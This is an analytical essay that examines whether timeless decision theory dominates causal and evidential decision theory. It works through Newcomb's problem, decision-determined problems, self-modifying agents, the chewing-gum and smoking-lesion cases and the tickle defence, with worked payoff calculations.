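Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT recommends low-scoring actions on a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. This suggests a looser kind of dominance, in which A dominates B if A does well on every problem where B does well, and also on some problems where B does badly.

A decision procedure can dominate another under the looser definition but not under the strict one. Suppose the class contains two problems, the most anyone can earn on either is $100, and doing well means earning at least $80.

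| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | $95 | $90 |
| Procedure B | $100 | $10 |

A does well on both problems and B does well on only one, so A dominates B in the looser sense. A doesn't strictly dominate B, because it earns $5 less on Problem 1. Most people would prefer A unless they expected to meet Problem 1 far more often than Problem 2.

A procedure can also dominate another strictly without dominating it in the looser sense. If A and B both earned $100 on Problem 1, and A earned $20 on Problem 2 while B earned $10, then A would strictly dominate B, but there would be no problem on which A did well and B did badly, as the looser sense requires.

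The looser definition also needs a standard for doing well. This can't be a fixed sum, because $1,000 is an excellent result if that is all the money on offer but a poor one in Newcomb's problem. One could instead compare each procedure with the best that any agent can expect, which in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor is $990,000. (The largest payoff in the table is $1,001,000, but no way of choosing makes that likely.) This comparison still needs a cutoff for how far below the best an agent can fall before she counts as doing badly. In the example above, raising the cutoff from $80 to $98 would mean that A did well on neither problem.

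A single problem on which TDT earns slightly less than CDT is enough to refute strict dominance on any class that includes that problem, but it may not refute the looser claim. From here on, "dominates" has the strict sense unless the looser one is mentioned.

### Why the class needs a limit

No decision procedure strictly dominates any other across all possible problems. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who punishes agents for running a particular decision algorithm, Q. Suppose he gives nothing to agents who run Q and a million dollars to everyone else, whatever they choose and however good Q is.

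Q can be any algorithm, so for any two procedures A and B, there is a problem k in which the predictor penalizes A-agents but not B-agents. V(A, k) is then $0 and V(B, k) is $1,000,000, so A doesn't dominate B. Reversing the roles shows that B doesn't dominate A either. The same argument applies to TDT, since a predictor can penalize timeless agents too.

A predictor can also reward agents for following a silly procedure. Yudkowsky describes an agent who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. If a predictor pays a million dollars to agents with exactly this algorithm and nothing to anyone else, this agent will earn more than every sensible agent in that problem, but few people would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically.

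If the payoffs depend only on what an agent chooses, she can work out what kind of problem she is in and use whichever procedure does best there. For example, she can take one box in Newcomb's problem and chew the gum in the chewing gum problem. But switching between procedures is itself a procedure, and a predictor can penalize her for using it.

### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

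Yudkowsky responds by restricting the class of problems according to what the payoff depends on. In an action-determined problem, the only things about the agent that affect the payoff are the actions she has already taken. Choosing between vanilla and chocolate is usually action-determined, because the shop hands over whichever flavour she orders, however she made the decision. The payoff can also depend on luck, as long as the odds are the same for everyone who takes the same action.

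A record of equal payoffs is not enough to show that a problem belongs in this class. The payoff must be the same for any agent who might take the action, including kinds of agent who have never taken it. Suppose that everyone who has taken a new vaccine has stayed well and everyone who has refused it has fallen ill, but that the vaccine works only in people with a certain gene, which everyone who has taken it so far happened to carry. In the record so far, the payoff seems to depend only on the action, but a person without the gene would fall ill if she took the vaccine, even though she did exactly what the healthy people did.

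A timeless agent's choice depends on how the predictor works, but she can't tell that from the payouts alone. A long record in which one-boxers leave with a million and two-boxers leave with a thousand is equally consistent with a predictor who works out what people will choose and one who tests for a gene, if all the one-boxers so far have carried it and none of the two-boxers have.

Newcomb's problem is not action-determined. When the predictor fills the opaque box, the agent has not yet acted, and what he goes by is what she is going to choose. To take in such cases, Yudkowsky defines a wider class. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except what she chooses, or would choose, in decisions that she actually faces. Any two agents who would make the same choices must then have the same expected payoff:

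if A and B choose alike in problem k, then V(A, k) = V(B, k).

Every action-determined problem meets this condition. So does the usual version of Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor makes mistakes, as long as he is equally likely to make them about any two agents who choose alike. The problem falls outside the class if he predicts some one-boxers more accurately than others. If he is right about one 99% of the time and about another, whose thinking is harder to follow, only 60% of the time, they can expect $990,000 and $600,000 for the same choice.

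The same is true of the version that Nozick published. Yudkowsky cites a footnote in which Nozick adds that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to decide by some random method, such as tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box because of a coin toss therefore gets nothing, while an agent who takes one box after thinking it over gets a million. The predictor treats them differently because of how they decided, even though they made the same choice.

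There are at least two ways to bring Nozick's problem back into the class. One is to count "toss a coin" as a third option alongside one box and two, so that the agents have made different choices after all. The other is to change the rule, so that the predictor fills the box with the same probability *x* that the agent will take only that box. Her expected payoff is then

x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000.

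Flipping a fair coin now earns $500,500 on average, and the agent does best by setting *x* to 1, which means not using the coin. Neither repair changes what a timeless agent does, but the need for a repair shows that whether a problem is decision-determined can depend on what counts as a choice.

The chewing-gum problem needs similar care because the gene that makes people ill is a fact about the agent. The problem belongs in the class only if one treats the gene as part of the agent's circumstances and assumes that it is equally common among users of every procedure. If causal agents carried the gene more often than evidential agents, they would have worse health for a reason unrelated to their choices.

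The phrase "decisions that she actually faces" also excludes some problems. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who wins the coin toss is paid according to what she would have done had she lost, a decision she never faces. The phrase excludes the blackmail case for the same reason. An agent that would refuse to pay benefits from how it would answer a letter that does not arrive 99.6% of the time.

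### Whether the restriction is fair

Some restriction is unavoidable, but a suspicious reader will wonder whether Yudkowsky chose this one to fit the problems that TDT wins. On decision-determined problems, no procedure can earn more than one that reliably finds the choice with the best payoff, and TDT's supporters argue that TDT does this. The argument for dominance therefore depends heavily on the restriction.

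The definition has the advantage of mentioning no particular procedure, so it excludes a predictor who pays timeless agents a bonus as well as one who fines them. It also gives a clear sense in which the predictor in Newcomb's problem is fair. Two-boxers complain that he rewards irrationality, and Yudkowsky replies that he rewards a choice, whatever reasoning leads to it. For example, the alphabetical agent picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Offered "one box" or "two boxes", she takes one box and can expect to leave with a million, although her reason is absurd. If someone renames the second option "both boxes", she takes that instead and can expect only a thousand. In each case the predictor pays her as he would pay a philosopher who made the same choice.

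A causal decision theorist has a good answer to this. She may reply that it doesn't help her that anyone who takes one box gets the million, because an agent who follows CDT takes both. If her procedure settles her choice, a predictor who punishes two-boxers punishes everyone who uses her procedure, just as the predictor who hates Q-agents does. The boxes were filled before she chose, so from her point of view both predictors have penalised her for the kind of agent she is. She can then ask why it is fair to penalise her for what her procedure recommends but unfair to penalise her for how it reaches that recommendation.

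I think the difference between a predictor that responds to an agent's choice and one that responds to its decision procedure is real only at the level of procedures. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could ignore how the agent decides and consider only what it chooses. A designer who wanted the million could change that choice and leave the rest of the agent's mind alone. If the predictor instead penalized agents for using procedure Q, she would have to replace Q itself, because changing what it chose wouldn't help. This difference matters to someone comparing or designing procedures, but it is much less useful to an agent that already has one and wants to know which boxes to take.

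The choice of where to stop is harder to defend. A causal decision theorist could restrict the class to action-determined problems, where nobody acts on a prediction and TDT has no advantage. A supporter of UDT could widen it to include decisions that the agent never faces. TDT would then no longer dominate every rival, because a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where paying has the higher ex ante value. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives failures of this kind as the reason FDT and UDT superseded TDT. Yudkowsky draws the boundary between these two, but the principle for including choices the agent has yet to make doesn't obviously exclude choices she would have made if a coin had landed differently.

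That objection weakens the comparison with CDT and EDT less than it weakens any claim that TDT is the best procedure of all. TDT could dominate both older theories on decision-determined problems and still lose to UDT on a wider class. A more practical worry is that few real predictors meet Yudkowsky's condition. A lender looks at income and past debts, and a negotiator may rely on the other side's face or reputation, so they will often treat two people differently even when both would have made the same choice. Comparing procedures on problems like these would require estimating how often each kind of predictor occurs and comparing average results. A procedure could do much better on average without dominating any of the others.

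## The comparison with causal decision theory

Yudkowsky thinks that CDT is already as good as a decision procedure can be when nobody predicts the agent. His argument that TDT dominates CDT builds on this. It runs through an imaginary agent called Gloria, who works out what each choice pays to the people who make it, and then makes the one that pays best. In numbered steps, the argument goes roughly as follows:

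1. On action-determined problems, where the only thing about an agent that affects the payoff is what she has already done, no agent does better than a causal agent.
2. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, which means that it belongs to the wider class where the payoff may also depend on choices the agent has yet to make.
3. On decision-determined problems, no agent does better than Gloria.
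4. On decision-determined problems that she fully understands, a timeless agent chooses as Gloria does.
5. So a timeless agent matches a causal agent on action-determined problems, and never does worse than one on decision-determined problems.
6. In Newcomb's problem, which is decision-determined, the timeless agent does better.

If all of this is right, TDT dominates CDT on decision-determined problems. That conclusion doesn't strictly need the premises about action-determined problems, since no causal agent can beat someone who chooses as Gloria does, but those premises explain where CDT goes wrong. On Yudkowsky's diagnosis, CDT suits problems in which only past actions matter, but its formula still gives answers in problems where other things matter too.

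### Gloria

Because agents who choose alike in a decision-determined problem have the same expected payoff, each option *a* has a single number f(a), the payoff that anyone who chooses it can expect. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, f(one box) is $900,000 and f(two boxes) is $101,000. Gloria knows f and takes the option for which it is largest, breaking ties alphabetically. Any other agent A will take some option *b*, so for every decision-determined problem k,

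V(A, k) = f(b) ≤ V(Gloria, k).

The proof is barely more than a definition. Gloria can't lose because she knows from the start what every choice is worth, and the restriction to decision-determined problems guarantees that each choice has a definite value.

A causal decision theorist can accept this premise without conceding anything. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent, Randy, who watches Gloria reach for one box and shouts that she would be a thousand dollars richer with both. Randy suspects her of believing that her choice causes the box to be filled. Gloria needn't believe this, since she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem from a small file and looks up the best-paying choice. At this point Yudkowsky claims only that such an agent is possible and that nobody outperforms her, not that she is rational.

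Yudkowsky's explanation of Gloria's success is more contentious. Suppose that Randy can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000, but the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due on Wednesday. If Randy knows about the deposit but ignores it when deciding, he will press orange and end up $991,000 worse off than if he had pressed brown. Yudkowsky thinks that causal agents make a similar mistake in Newcomb's problem. In his view, their choice determines what the predictor foresaw, and so what is in the box, but they ignore this when choosing, whereas Gloria takes account of everything that her choice determines.

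But cancelling the deposit is an effect of pressing the button, so a causal agent would count it, whereas the contents of the opaque box are not an effect of taking one box or two. The comparison only works for someone who already agrees that an agent should weigh what her choice determines as well as what it causes, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Problems without predictors

The claim that nobody beats a causal agent on action-determined problems looks almost as safe as the claim about Gloria. If the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except her action, f(a) is the expected result of doing *a*, which is what the causal formula calculates. Yudkowsky adds that on these problems a causal agent never has a reason to pay for the chance to bind herself in advance, or to avoid free information.

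There is an exception if the agent can forget. Suppose an experimenter wakes her twice in one day, in a room without a clock, and wipes her memory in between. Each time he asks her to say "red" or "blue". He pays her $100 if she says "red" both times, $10 if she says "blue" both times, and nothing otherwise. The payoff depends only on what she has said, so the problem is action-determined. Yet a causal agent who expects to say "blue" at the other waking reasons that "blue" now earns $10 and "red" earns nothing, so she says "blue" both times, as she expected. A timeless agent performs the same computation on the same input at each waking, so one logical node determines both answers, and she says "red". The premise therefore needs to be restricted to agents who remember what they have done, though this exception doesn't count against TDT.

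With memory intact, it is easy to see why TDT should reduce to CDT on these problems. The agent's computation can affect the payoff only through her act, so setting the output of the computation to *a* has the same consequences as setting the act to *a*. For FDT, the later version of the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which all three procedures agree. Apart from the computation behind the act, everything that correlates with the act in the agent's diagram must do so because the act causes it. If U is the payoff, then

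E(U | a) = E(U | do(Act = a)) = E(U | do(L = a)).

This is a condition on the agent's diagram, and her diagram may be wrong. Suppose a timeless agent mistakes a stranger for her twin in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. She will cooperate, while a causal agent in her place would defect and earn one more point whatever the stranger does (with the payoffs of 1 to 4 used earlier). The stranger isn't predicting anyone, so the problem is action-determined, and TDT does worse than CDT on it. This is why the fourth premise has to specify an agent who fully understands the problem. Like a causal agent, a timeless agent needs to be right about what causes what, but she also needs to be right about who is running which computation.

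### From Gloria to TDT

The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim that a timeless agent chooses as Gloria does. Yudkowsky says he is aiming for a general theory that has Gloria as a special case, but nobody can check whether he has one without a formal statement of TDT.

The two do agree in Newcomb's problem, where the timeless calculation gives exactly the values of f. To establish the premise in general, one would have to show that for every decision-determined problem and every option *a*,

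Σ U(o) × P(o | do(L = a), s) = f(a),

or at least that the same option comes out best on both sides.

Such a proof would need a rule for drawing the diagram. Without one, a supporter of TDT can put the arrows wherever they give Gloria's answer, and the premise becomes true by stipulation. The rule would have to place below L exactly the parts of the problem that depend on the agent's choice. If it leaves out an arrow to the predictor, the timeless agent takes both boxes, as a causal agent does, and if it adds an arrow to a stranger, she cooperates with someone who isn't her twin.

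A proof would also have to account for what the agent knows. The formula conditions on her starting state, *s*, while f(a) is an average taken before the problem begins. The two can differ if she has already learned something about the prediction, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where she chooses after the driver has rescued her.

Problems with several choices raise another difficulty, because the timeless procedure picks one output at a time, whereas Gloria picks the best-paying combination of choices and then carries it out. If the memory experiment includes a clock, the agent knows whether it is morning or evening, and her two answers come from the same algorithm applied to different inputs. By Yudkowsky's definition, these are different computations. If they get separate, unconnected logical nodes, a timeless agent who expects to say "blue" in the evening will say "blue" in the morning, and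 can end up with $10 where Gloria gets $100. A causal agent who happened to expect "red" would also get $100. A sensible version of TDT would probably connect the two nodes, but someone still has to specify how.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim than the numbered argument does. They say that FDT appears to be superior on fair problems, and that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem on which it does worse than a rival theory. They also concede that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely. Their failure to find a counterexample is some evidence for their claim, but it would be stronger evidence if the search had been done by people other than the theory's inventors, and if there were an agreed way to tell a real counterexample from an unfair problem.

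The closest thing to a proof of dominance concerns UDT, the policy-choosing relative of TDT. Researchers have built a version called modal UDT in provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove. Both the agent and the problem are logical formulas, and the agent searches for proofs that its actions lead to good outcomes. The post *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival agent of this kind if two conditions hold. The problem must provably give the same outcome to any two agents that act alike, and modal UDT's proof system must be able to prove both what the rival does and what outcome it gets. An earlier theorem had shown that for every such problem, *some* version of modal UDT does as well as possible.

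This is encouraging, but it falls short of dominance because it shows only that for every problem, some version of modal UDT succeeds. Each version reasons from an extra assumption, and the version that succeeds on one problem may not succeed on the next. Dominance requires a single procedure that does no worse on any problem. An agent who gets a suitable assumption for each problem is in much the same position as Gloria, who starts out knowing f.

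### A causal agent who can rewrite herself

Yudkowsky has another argument against CDT that uses only causal reasoning, so it doesn't depend on any of this. Suppose a causal agent can change her own decision procedure. At six in the morning she learns that a 99% accurate predictor will study her at seven and offer her the two boxes at eight. If she rewrites herself to take one box, this will *cause* the predictor to expect one box, and she can expect $990,000. If she doesn't, she can expect $11,000. By her own causal reasoning, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite.

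A CDT agent would not pay anything for a rewrite that made her give up gum in the chewing-gum problem, because it wouldn't change whether she has the dangerous gene. So although two-boxers often treat this problem and Newcomb's problem as alike, a CDT agent who considers them in advance treats them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a smoker who would eagerly commit herself to taking one box but would refuse to commit herself to giving up cigarettes.

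A rewrite that covers only Newcomb's problem will not help with problems involving other predictors. Yudkowsky imagines Reena, a causal agent who can make resolutions that bind her. If she knows she will face a decision-determined problem but not which one, she can't resolve on a particular choice, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If she might find herself in the middle of such a problem at any time without warning, she should make this resolution for all of them. She and Gloria already act alike on action-determined problems, so the resolution in effect turns her into Gloria.

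Wanting a different procedure doesn't always show that the old one is flawed. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a superintelligence that can read thoughts offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and threatens to kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her isn't enough, because the parent would then be choosing by consequences. A parent who could rewrite herself should make herself choose alphabetically for that hour. Yudkowsky doesn't think this discredits choosing by consequences. He therefore counts a wish to rewrite oneself against a procedure only when the problem is decision-determined, so this argument relies on the same restriction as the argument through Gloria.

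The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. Someone who valued being a causal agent for its own sake, above any sum of money, would not rewrite herself. Yudkowsky reasonably calls her consistency trivial, since an agent who valued choosing alphabetically for its own sake would be consistent in the same way. He also admits that there is no formal method for comparing the expected utilities of decision procedures, so the argument has to rely on particular problems where the consequences are easy to calculate.

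### Predictions made before the rewrite

Suppose the same agent doesn't think about rewriting herself until half past seven, after the predictor has studied her. The rewrite can no longer affect *p*, her probability that the opaque box will be full, so it will only cost her the extra thousand.

| Time of the decision to rewrite | Expected payoff if she rewrites herself to take one box | Expected payoff if she doesn't |
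|---|---|---|
| 6:00, before the predictor studies her | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 7:30, after he has studied her | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Soares and Fallenstein find the same reversal when the agent in their prisoner's dilemma between copies can rewrite itself. A causal agent will rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying but turn down the same rewrite afterwards, because it then regards its copy's decision about whether to rewrite as independent of its own, even though the two are bound to decide alike. Its preferences stay the same, but its view of which events its decision can affect changes.

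So Reena goes too far when she resolves to imitate Gloria on every decision-determined problem. By her own reasoning, the resolution helps her only with predictions that people make after it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent would rewrite itself to always choose whatever looked best by causal reasoning at the time of the rewrite. Arbital, an online reference work, has an entry on this successor under the name *Son of CDT*.

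Suppose that two predictors are each 99% accurate. One studied a causal agent yesterday, the other will study her tomorrow, and each will then offer her two boxes. If she rewrites herself today, she will take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second, so she can expect $11,000 and $990,000 respectively. A timeless agent can expect $990,000 from each. The self-modification argument therefore shows that a causal agent has reason to abandon CDT, but not that she has reason to adopt TDT.

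Soares and Fallenstein argue that old predictions need not matter less as time passes, because anyone who has an artificial agent's original source code can set up a new problem that began before the agent rewrote itself. In their example, a researcher obtains the code of an agent that trades stocks. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. She knows this, so she uses the old code to predict whether the agent will take that chance.

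A causal agent treats whatever the researcher learns from its old code as settled. If she has concluded that it will pay, she will release the virus even if the agent rewrites itself to refuse, and refusing will lose it $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal agent certain of this might pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite. An agent that treated the prediction and its own decision as results of the same computation would accept the rewrite. The researcher would foresee this and not release the virus.

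Yudkowsky compares the causal agent's attitude to a blind spot. In one of his examples, a black hole is heading for Earth. A clear box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and an opaque box holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. The predictor has already left. A causal agent agrees that it would have been better for everyone if she had changed her decision procedure in time, regrets that she didn't, and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky thinks she should change it now, since the predictor will have foreseen that too.

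This shows clearly what two-boxing loses, but it doesn't show that the causal agent has overlooked anything. She knows about the prediction and accepts that agents who change their minds at this stage usually find a full box, but she denies that this gives her a reason to change hers. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT favours one procedure before the prediction and another after it, and consider this rational. There is a case for their view, because the rewrite has a benefit at six o'clock that it lacks at half past seven. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for a procedure that an agent has no reason to abandon as soon as she can.

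### Predictors who are barely better than chance

TDT has the same break-even point as EDT, 50.05%, but its figures differ from CDT's for even weaker predictors. If *q* is the predictor's accuracy, a timeless agent puts the advantage of taking both boxes at

$1,000 − (2q − 1) × $1,000,000.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent calculates that taking both boxes gains $1,000 over taking one, whatever the predictor's accuracy *q*, so its calculation agrees with the timeless agent's only when *q* is 1/2.

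| Predictor's accuracy | Advantage of two boxes, by TDT | Advantage of two boxes, by CDT | Timeless agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | both |
| 50.01% | $800 | $1,000 | both |
| 50.05% | $0 | $1,000 | either |
| 51% | −$19,000 | $1,000 | one |
| 90% | −$799,000 | $1,000 | one |

Yudkowsky argues that CDT is the wrong way to calculate expected utility even if the predictor does only 0.0001 better than chance. In the second row, which shows this case, the calculations differ by $200, but both agents still take both boxes. With a predictor this weak, the possible prize in the opaque box would have to be more than $5 million for the timeless agent to take only that box.

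When the options form a continuous range, there is no such threshold, and a small change in the calculation usually changes the choice only slightly. Suppose an agent can put any sum of *x* dollars into a joint venture that returns her 20√x dollars. Her profit, 20√x − x, is greatest when she puts in $100. Her partner has already paid his share. He paid slightly more if he expected more from her, so each dollar he predicted is worth an extra *e* dollars to her. A causal agent takes his share as given and still puts in $100. A timeless agent who thinks he predicted her exactly maximises 20√x − x + ex, and puts in 100/(1 − e)² dollars.

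If *e* is 0.1, she puts in $123.46 and makes $111.11, while the causal agent makes $110. If *e* is 0.0001, she puts in two cents more than the causal agent and makes about a ten-thousandth of a cent more. This is enough for dominance, since the definition sets no minimum for how much better a procedure must do, but it is hard to imagine anyone changing her decision theory over so small a gain.

Yudkowsky thinks a timeless agent should ignore weak dependence between her computation and other people's behaviour only if considering predictors makes her do worse on other problems. He thinks it doesn't, because TDT reduces to CDT when there are no predictors. But she has to estimate how strong the dependence is, and she may get it wrong, for example by mistaking a stranger for her twin. If the true figure is 0.0001, her error could easily be larger than that.

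Stronger dependence is a bigger problem for CDT. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent could face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy. If the payoffs range from 0 to 3, as in their dilemma between copies, and the programmers do whatever they expect the agent to do, a causal agent still defects, even though cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

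Many real predictors also pose problems outside the class on which Gloria is unbeatable. A driver who looks for a blush before he rescues a hitchhiker is responding partly to what she will do and partly to how easily she blushes. Yudkowsky calls such problems "decision-contaminated" and says that Gloria would call herself inapplicable to them. He can still argue that a causal agent leaves something out of her calculation on these problems, but he can't appeal to the proof that nobody outperforms Gloria.

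### Reputation and repeated play

A defender of CDT might reply that real predictors mostly rely on reputation, and that causal agents can protect their reputations. If the driver looks up how a hitchhiker has treated other drivers, a causal agent has an ordinary reason to keep her promises. The same is true in Newcomb's problem if she expects to play it again. Taking one box now costs her $1,000, but she comes out ahead if it raises the chance of a full box next time by more than 0.1 percentage points.

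Suppose there are five rounds, and the predictor fills the box in the first round and afterwards fills it whenever the agent took one box in the round before. A causal agent takes one box four times and both boxes in the last round, for a total of $5,001,000. A timeless agent does the same. The problem is action-determined because the predictor looks only at past actions. An agent that took one box every time would earn $1,000 less than either.

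The causal reason to take one box disappears if the predictor doesn't rely on the player's past choices. Yudkowsky describes a predictor who is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, whatever they did in earlier rounds. If someone takes one box five times in a row and then takes both, there is still a 90% chance that the opaque box in the sixth round is empty. A causal agent takes both boxes every time, because her present choice can't affect any later prediction.

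Yudkowsky also considers a predictor who uses past behaviour but can follow the agent's reasoning as well. Suppose again that there are five rounds and everyone knows it. In the fifth, a causal agent has no future predictions to influence, so she will take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so he will leave the opaque box empty in that round whatever she did before. She therefore gains nothing in round five by taking one box in round four, so she will take both boxes in round four as well, which he can also foresee. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so she takes both boxes throughout. If the predictor makes no mistakes, she leaves with $5,000, while a timeless agent leaves with $5,000,000.

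An uncertain number of rounds doesn't necessarily help her. Yudkowsky points out that the argument still works if everyone knows there will be no more than a googolplex of them (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If the game ever reached that round, she would take both boxes, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The argument fails only if there is always some chance of another round, because then no round is certain to be the last.

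The backward induction is much more fragile than it sounds, because it requires the predictor to be practically certain that he is dealing with a causal agent. If he has some doubt, her taking one box in round four is evidence to him that she may do the same in round five. She should take one box in round four if that raises her chance of a full box in round five by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the induction then can't continue to earlier rounds. A causal agent facing a predictor with ordinary human uncertainty might therefore take one box for most of a long series, though she would still take both at the end. A timeless agent who thinks the predictor can foresee her last choice takes one box even then, so the induction has no empty final box to start from.

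## The comparison with evidential decision theory

Newcomb's problem doesn't favor TDT over EDT, because both kinds of agent take one box and expect the same payoff. The argument through Gloria doesn't favor TDT much either, because an evidential agent chooses much as Gloria does. If the evidential agent's statistics are right, the payoff she would expect on learning that she had made a choice is the one people who make it usually get. If TDT earns more than EDT on any problem, it must be one where an act is evidence of something that the agent's decision doesn't help determine.

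### Chewing gum

Yudkowsky's example begins with a study in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study finds a gene that causes both the abscesses and a fondness for gum. When the researchers separate carriers of the gene from non-carriers, they find that chewing gum slightly protects both groups.

| | Carries the gene | Doesn't carry it |
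|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

The manuscript also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else. No mixture of the figures in the table can produce those rates, since chewers would die only 89% of the time even if they all carried the gene. Suppose instead that 95% of chewers and 5% of other people carry it. The overall rates are then:

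Chewers: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85%

Others: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15%

An evidential agent who knows these rates but nothing about her own genes puts her chance of death at 85% if she learns that she chews gum and 15% if she learns that she doesn't, so she gives up gum.

A causal agent starts from *g*, her probability that she carries the gene, and keeps it the same for both acts:

Chew: 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) = 0.08 + 0.81g

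Abstain: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) = 0.11 + 0.88g

Chewing lowers her risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between 3 and 10 percentage points, so she chews. A timeless agent gets the same figures because her diagram has an arrow from her computation to her chewing but none to her genes. If half the agents of every kind carry the gene, 55% of evidential agents die, compared with 48.5% of causal and timeless agents.

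Altair has a version based on a real parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, which lives mainly in cats. Infected rats lose some of their fear of cats, and some researchers have speculated that infected people become fonder of them. Let *s* be the small pleasure of adoring cats and *B* the large harm that the infection can do. An evidential agent adores cats only if

s / B > P(harm | adores cats) − P(harm | doesn't).

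If the harm is a thousand times as large as the pleasure, the agent gives up cats when adoring them is associated with an increase in risk of more than 0.1 percentage points. Altair objects to the agent using any such threshold, because her feelings about cats can't infect her.

TDT does better than EDT in these cases, but they are not predictive problems, because nobody in them predicts what the agent will do. The gum problem also isn't decision-determined, so the proof about Gloria doesn't cover it, unless one treats the gene as bad luck that is equally common among users of every decision procedure. Even then, TDT's advantage would not come from its treatment of predictors, since CDT does just as well.

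### Whose statistics?

An evidential agent also probably shouldn't apply the 85% and 15% to herself. Those rates describe people who chew or abstain mostly because they do or don't like gum, whereas she is abstaining because of a calculation about genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede this point about the best-known such problem, the smoking lesion. In their version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, an evidential agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. These are the same values she gives one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. But if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking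 couldn't be correlated with the lesion. For her statistics to be accurate, the people around her must decide differently from her, and she must be unaware of this.

She must also be unaware of her own tastes, because a love of smoking would tell her about the lesion before she decided anything. That makes the problem awkward even to state. Yudkowsky and Soares do it with two decision functions, one for an agent who values smoking at $1,000 and one for an agent who values it at −$1. The lesion determines which of the two controls her body, and she can't tell which one she is running. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion, and *q* the probability that the function without a taste for smoking would smoke anyway. The function with the taste compares:

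Smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping the cancer. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so the agent smokes. This extends FDT beyond Yudkowsky's first formulation of TDT, which left out agents who can't inspect their own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. That is a considerable concession from two critics of EDT, because the problem is a standard example of EDT doing badly.

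### The tickle defence

Most people who like gum know that they like it. If the gene works by giving people this taste, an agent can notice the taste before she decides, and it tells her what the act would otherwise have told her. Suppose that 95% of people who like gum carry the gene and 5% of the rest do. Suppose also that among people with the same taste, carriers are no more likely to chew than anyone else. The death rates are then:

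| | Likes gum | Doesn't like gum |
|---|---|---|
| Chews | 85% | 12% |
| Doesn't chew | 95% | 15% |

An evidential agent who knows her own taste will now chew, whichever column she is in. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the inclination, or "tickle", that she notices. TDT conditions on the agent's starting state, which is a similar safeguard.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to agents who feel no craving. He assumed that genes and any other causes influence a rational person's choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her act gives her no further evidence about the gene. Her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires is called a metatickle.

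Eells's argument applies equally to Newcomb's problem, because whatever the predictor detected must also have influenced the agent's choice through her beliefs and desires. An evidential agent who accepts the argument therefore takes both boxes. She can still chew gum in the gum problem, but in Newcomb's problem she usually finds the opaque box empty, as a causal agent does. If the defence works everywhere, it gives TDT a more relevant advantage over EDT than the gum problem did, because Newcomb's problem involves a predictor.

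Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether it does work in Newcomb's problem, by modelling deliberation as a process that takes time. As the agent thinks, she revises *x*, her probability that she will end up taking both boxes. She also has a view about how much more likely the opaque box is to be full if she takes one box than if she takes two. Call this difference the gap. One box looks better to an evidential agent when

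gap × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

or in other words when the gap is more than 0.001.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already built a model of this kind, and its results counted against the tickle defence. In his model, *x* moves towards whichever act currently looks better, and the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of either act. Suppose that the gap is 3.2x(1 − x). An undecided agent, with *x* at one half, has a gap of 0.8 and begins to favour one box. As she grows more confident that she will take one box, the gap shrinks, until *x* is about 0.03% and the gap is 0.001. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box but with no reason to prefer it. She ends up taking both boxes only if she began more than 99.97% sure that she would.

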